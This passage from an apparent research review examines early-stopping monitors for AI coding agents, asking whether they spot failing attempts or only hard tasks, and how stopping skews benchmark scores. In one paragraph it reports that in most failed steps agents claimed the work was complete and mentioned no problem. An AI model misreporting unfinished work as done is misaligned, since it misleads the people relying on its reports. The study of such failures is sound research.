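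Confident failures could be one reason. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on a series of changes to their own code, found that in 52% of failed steps the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no outstanding problem. Passing and failing sessions by the same model on the same step lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. If this holds more widely, rules based on step count also work largely by picking out hard tasks. StopLoss missed one confident failure, in which the agent had passed its own tests and was ready to finish. It also gave a risk of 0.955 to a run that passed, in which the agent kept trying to recover a broken terminal.

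### Which savings survive

If a harness stops a run that would have failed and leaves the task unsolved, it saves the remaining tokens whether the monitor recognised a bad attempt or a hard task. Despite the objection, StopLoss's lower cost per solve and Wang and colleagues' savings of 14.6% to 20.4% therefore still hold for the tasks they were measured on, subject to the reservations about thresholds and prices.

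If the monitor recognises hard tasks, the developer might do better to skip those tasks or send them to a stronger model before spending anything, so early stopping should be compared with that kind of filter. Srinivasan and colleagues go too far in claiming that such a filter is always better than stopping at 20,000 tokens. In their own data, the early steps raised the ordinary AUC from 0.57 to 0.61, so waiting adds some information about the task. A filter could still be the better choice, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified from the problem statement alone.

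They also compared stopping runs with choosing which tasks to attempt first. Given 2 million tokens, an agent that took the tasks in turn solved 53, while one that started with the most promising solved 162. The ranking used another model's results and the known average token use of each task, so a developer with new tasks would gain less. Adding a monitor to this kind of policy didn't help on a second agent's runs. In simulations, a monitor that acted after five turns needed a within-task AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93 before it helped. Those figures apply to an agent that doesn't have enough tokens to attempt all its tasks. Someone who has to attempt every task could benefit from a weaker monitor.

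The finding that new attempts succeed more often with the edits carried over also holds regardless of why the alarms went off, because Wang and colleagues compared restarts with and without the edits after the same alarms. Little evidence supports the idea that a monitor can pick out a bad attempt and replace it with a fresh one.

Wang and colleagues may have found some signal about individual attempts. Their monitor waits longer to decide than most of those in the critical studies, and its training included pairs of good and bad attempts at the same task. The version that Srinivasan and colleagues tested left out the training on unfinished code and made a single decision at 20,000 tokens, so its failure doesn't rule out a signal in the original. When Wang and colleagues removed the recent steps from the monitor's input, the share of failures it caught fell from 30.5% to 22.8%. Recent steps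 help, but they also reveal what the task is about, so this test can't show whether the improvement comes from information about the attempt or about the task.

The StopLoss data also can't show whether a monitor recognises failing runs or only hard tasks. Liang and colleagues collected one run per task from each agent, so we can't compare two attempts by the same agent at the same task. Their AUC controls for how much a run had already spent, but not for the task. The monitor could predict failure by the fifth step, with an AUC of 0.642 for Luna on Verified. This would be expected if it had learned to recognise hard tasks, but it doesn't prove that it had.

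*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that stopping runs whose outcome seemed clear saved 20% of steps on τ²-Bench, a non-coding benchmark, and that 84% of the predictions were correct. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that knowing each task's failure rate could give an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98 on that benchmark, so this result too could come mostly from recognising tasks.

### What would settle the question

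Wang and colleagues could start by calculating the within-task AUC on their existing repeated runs. A fuller test would run one agent about ten times on each of several hundred tasks, taken from software projects that the monitor had not seen in training. It would compare the monitor with a step limit, a filter based on the problem statement, random stopping at the same rate, and no stopping at all. With ten runs on each of 142 tasks that had both successes and failures, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could reliably detect a within-task AUC of about 0.55 or higher, which is precise enough to find any signal worth acting on.

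A more direct experiment would resume runs from the point of the alarm. *Termination Lag* (2026) describes related work that resumes runs from intermediate states to estimate the chance of success from each. Suppose an alarm goes off at step 20, and researchers continue from that state ten times and also restart the task from the beginning ten times. If the resumed runs succeed much less often, the original attempt had gone wrong and the alarm correctly flagged it. If both succeed equally rarely, the task is hard. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly argues for predicting the cause of a failure as well as the failure itself, since the cause determines whether to skip the task, change the model or try again.

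### Early stopping and benchmark scores

Stopping runs during a benchmark changes the score, and can change it more for one agent than for another. If stopped runs count as failures, the score drops whenever the monitor stops a run that would have succeeded. On the 213 tasks in the Pro subset, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.2%. With StopLoss on, they would have scored 48.8% and 46.0%, cutting Luna's lead from 17 points to 3. Leaving stopped runs out of the total instead overstates Luna's score, at 72.7%.

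Shi and colleagues instead record a predicted result when they stop a run. Their method, EarlyEval, uses one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure, and stops the run when either is confident enough. Stopping on predicted success can save many steps. In one 45-step run, the agent fixed the bug at step 23 with its only change to the source code. As with any grader, wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the overall score.

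On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs, predicted 95% of outcomes correctly and cut the number of steps by 26%. The scores of the 16 agents moved by an average of 1.1 points, and three agents changed rank by one place. That is accurate enough for a developer checking whether a prompt change broke something, but not for deciding which of two agents is better when their scores are a point apart.

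The average error may also understate the risk for a new model. The classifiers learn from earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that on another collection, EarlyEval's within-task AUC stayed close to chance, between 0.45 and 0.52, through the first five steps. A classifier that has learned which tasks usually fail will tend to predict failure on the tasks where a better model would improve. Predicted successes can also be wrong, since research cited in *Termination Lag* shows that an agent may write a correct fix and later undo it.

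Evaluators can measure these errors by letting some flagged runs finish. *CaPtain* (2026), a method for training robot agents, stops attempts that look hopeless but never cuts short a fixed 5% of them. A benchmark could choose a random share of its flagged runs to continue and estimate the score as

(*S* + *Fq*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of successes among runs that the monitor didn't flag, *F* the number of flagged runs, *q* the success rate of the flagged runs that continued, and *N* the total. For Luna on the Pro subset, continuing all 70 flagged runs would give (104 + 70 × 0.571) / 213 = 67.6%, the true score. Continuing only seven of them would preserve most of the savings, but the estimate would have a standard error of about 6 points.
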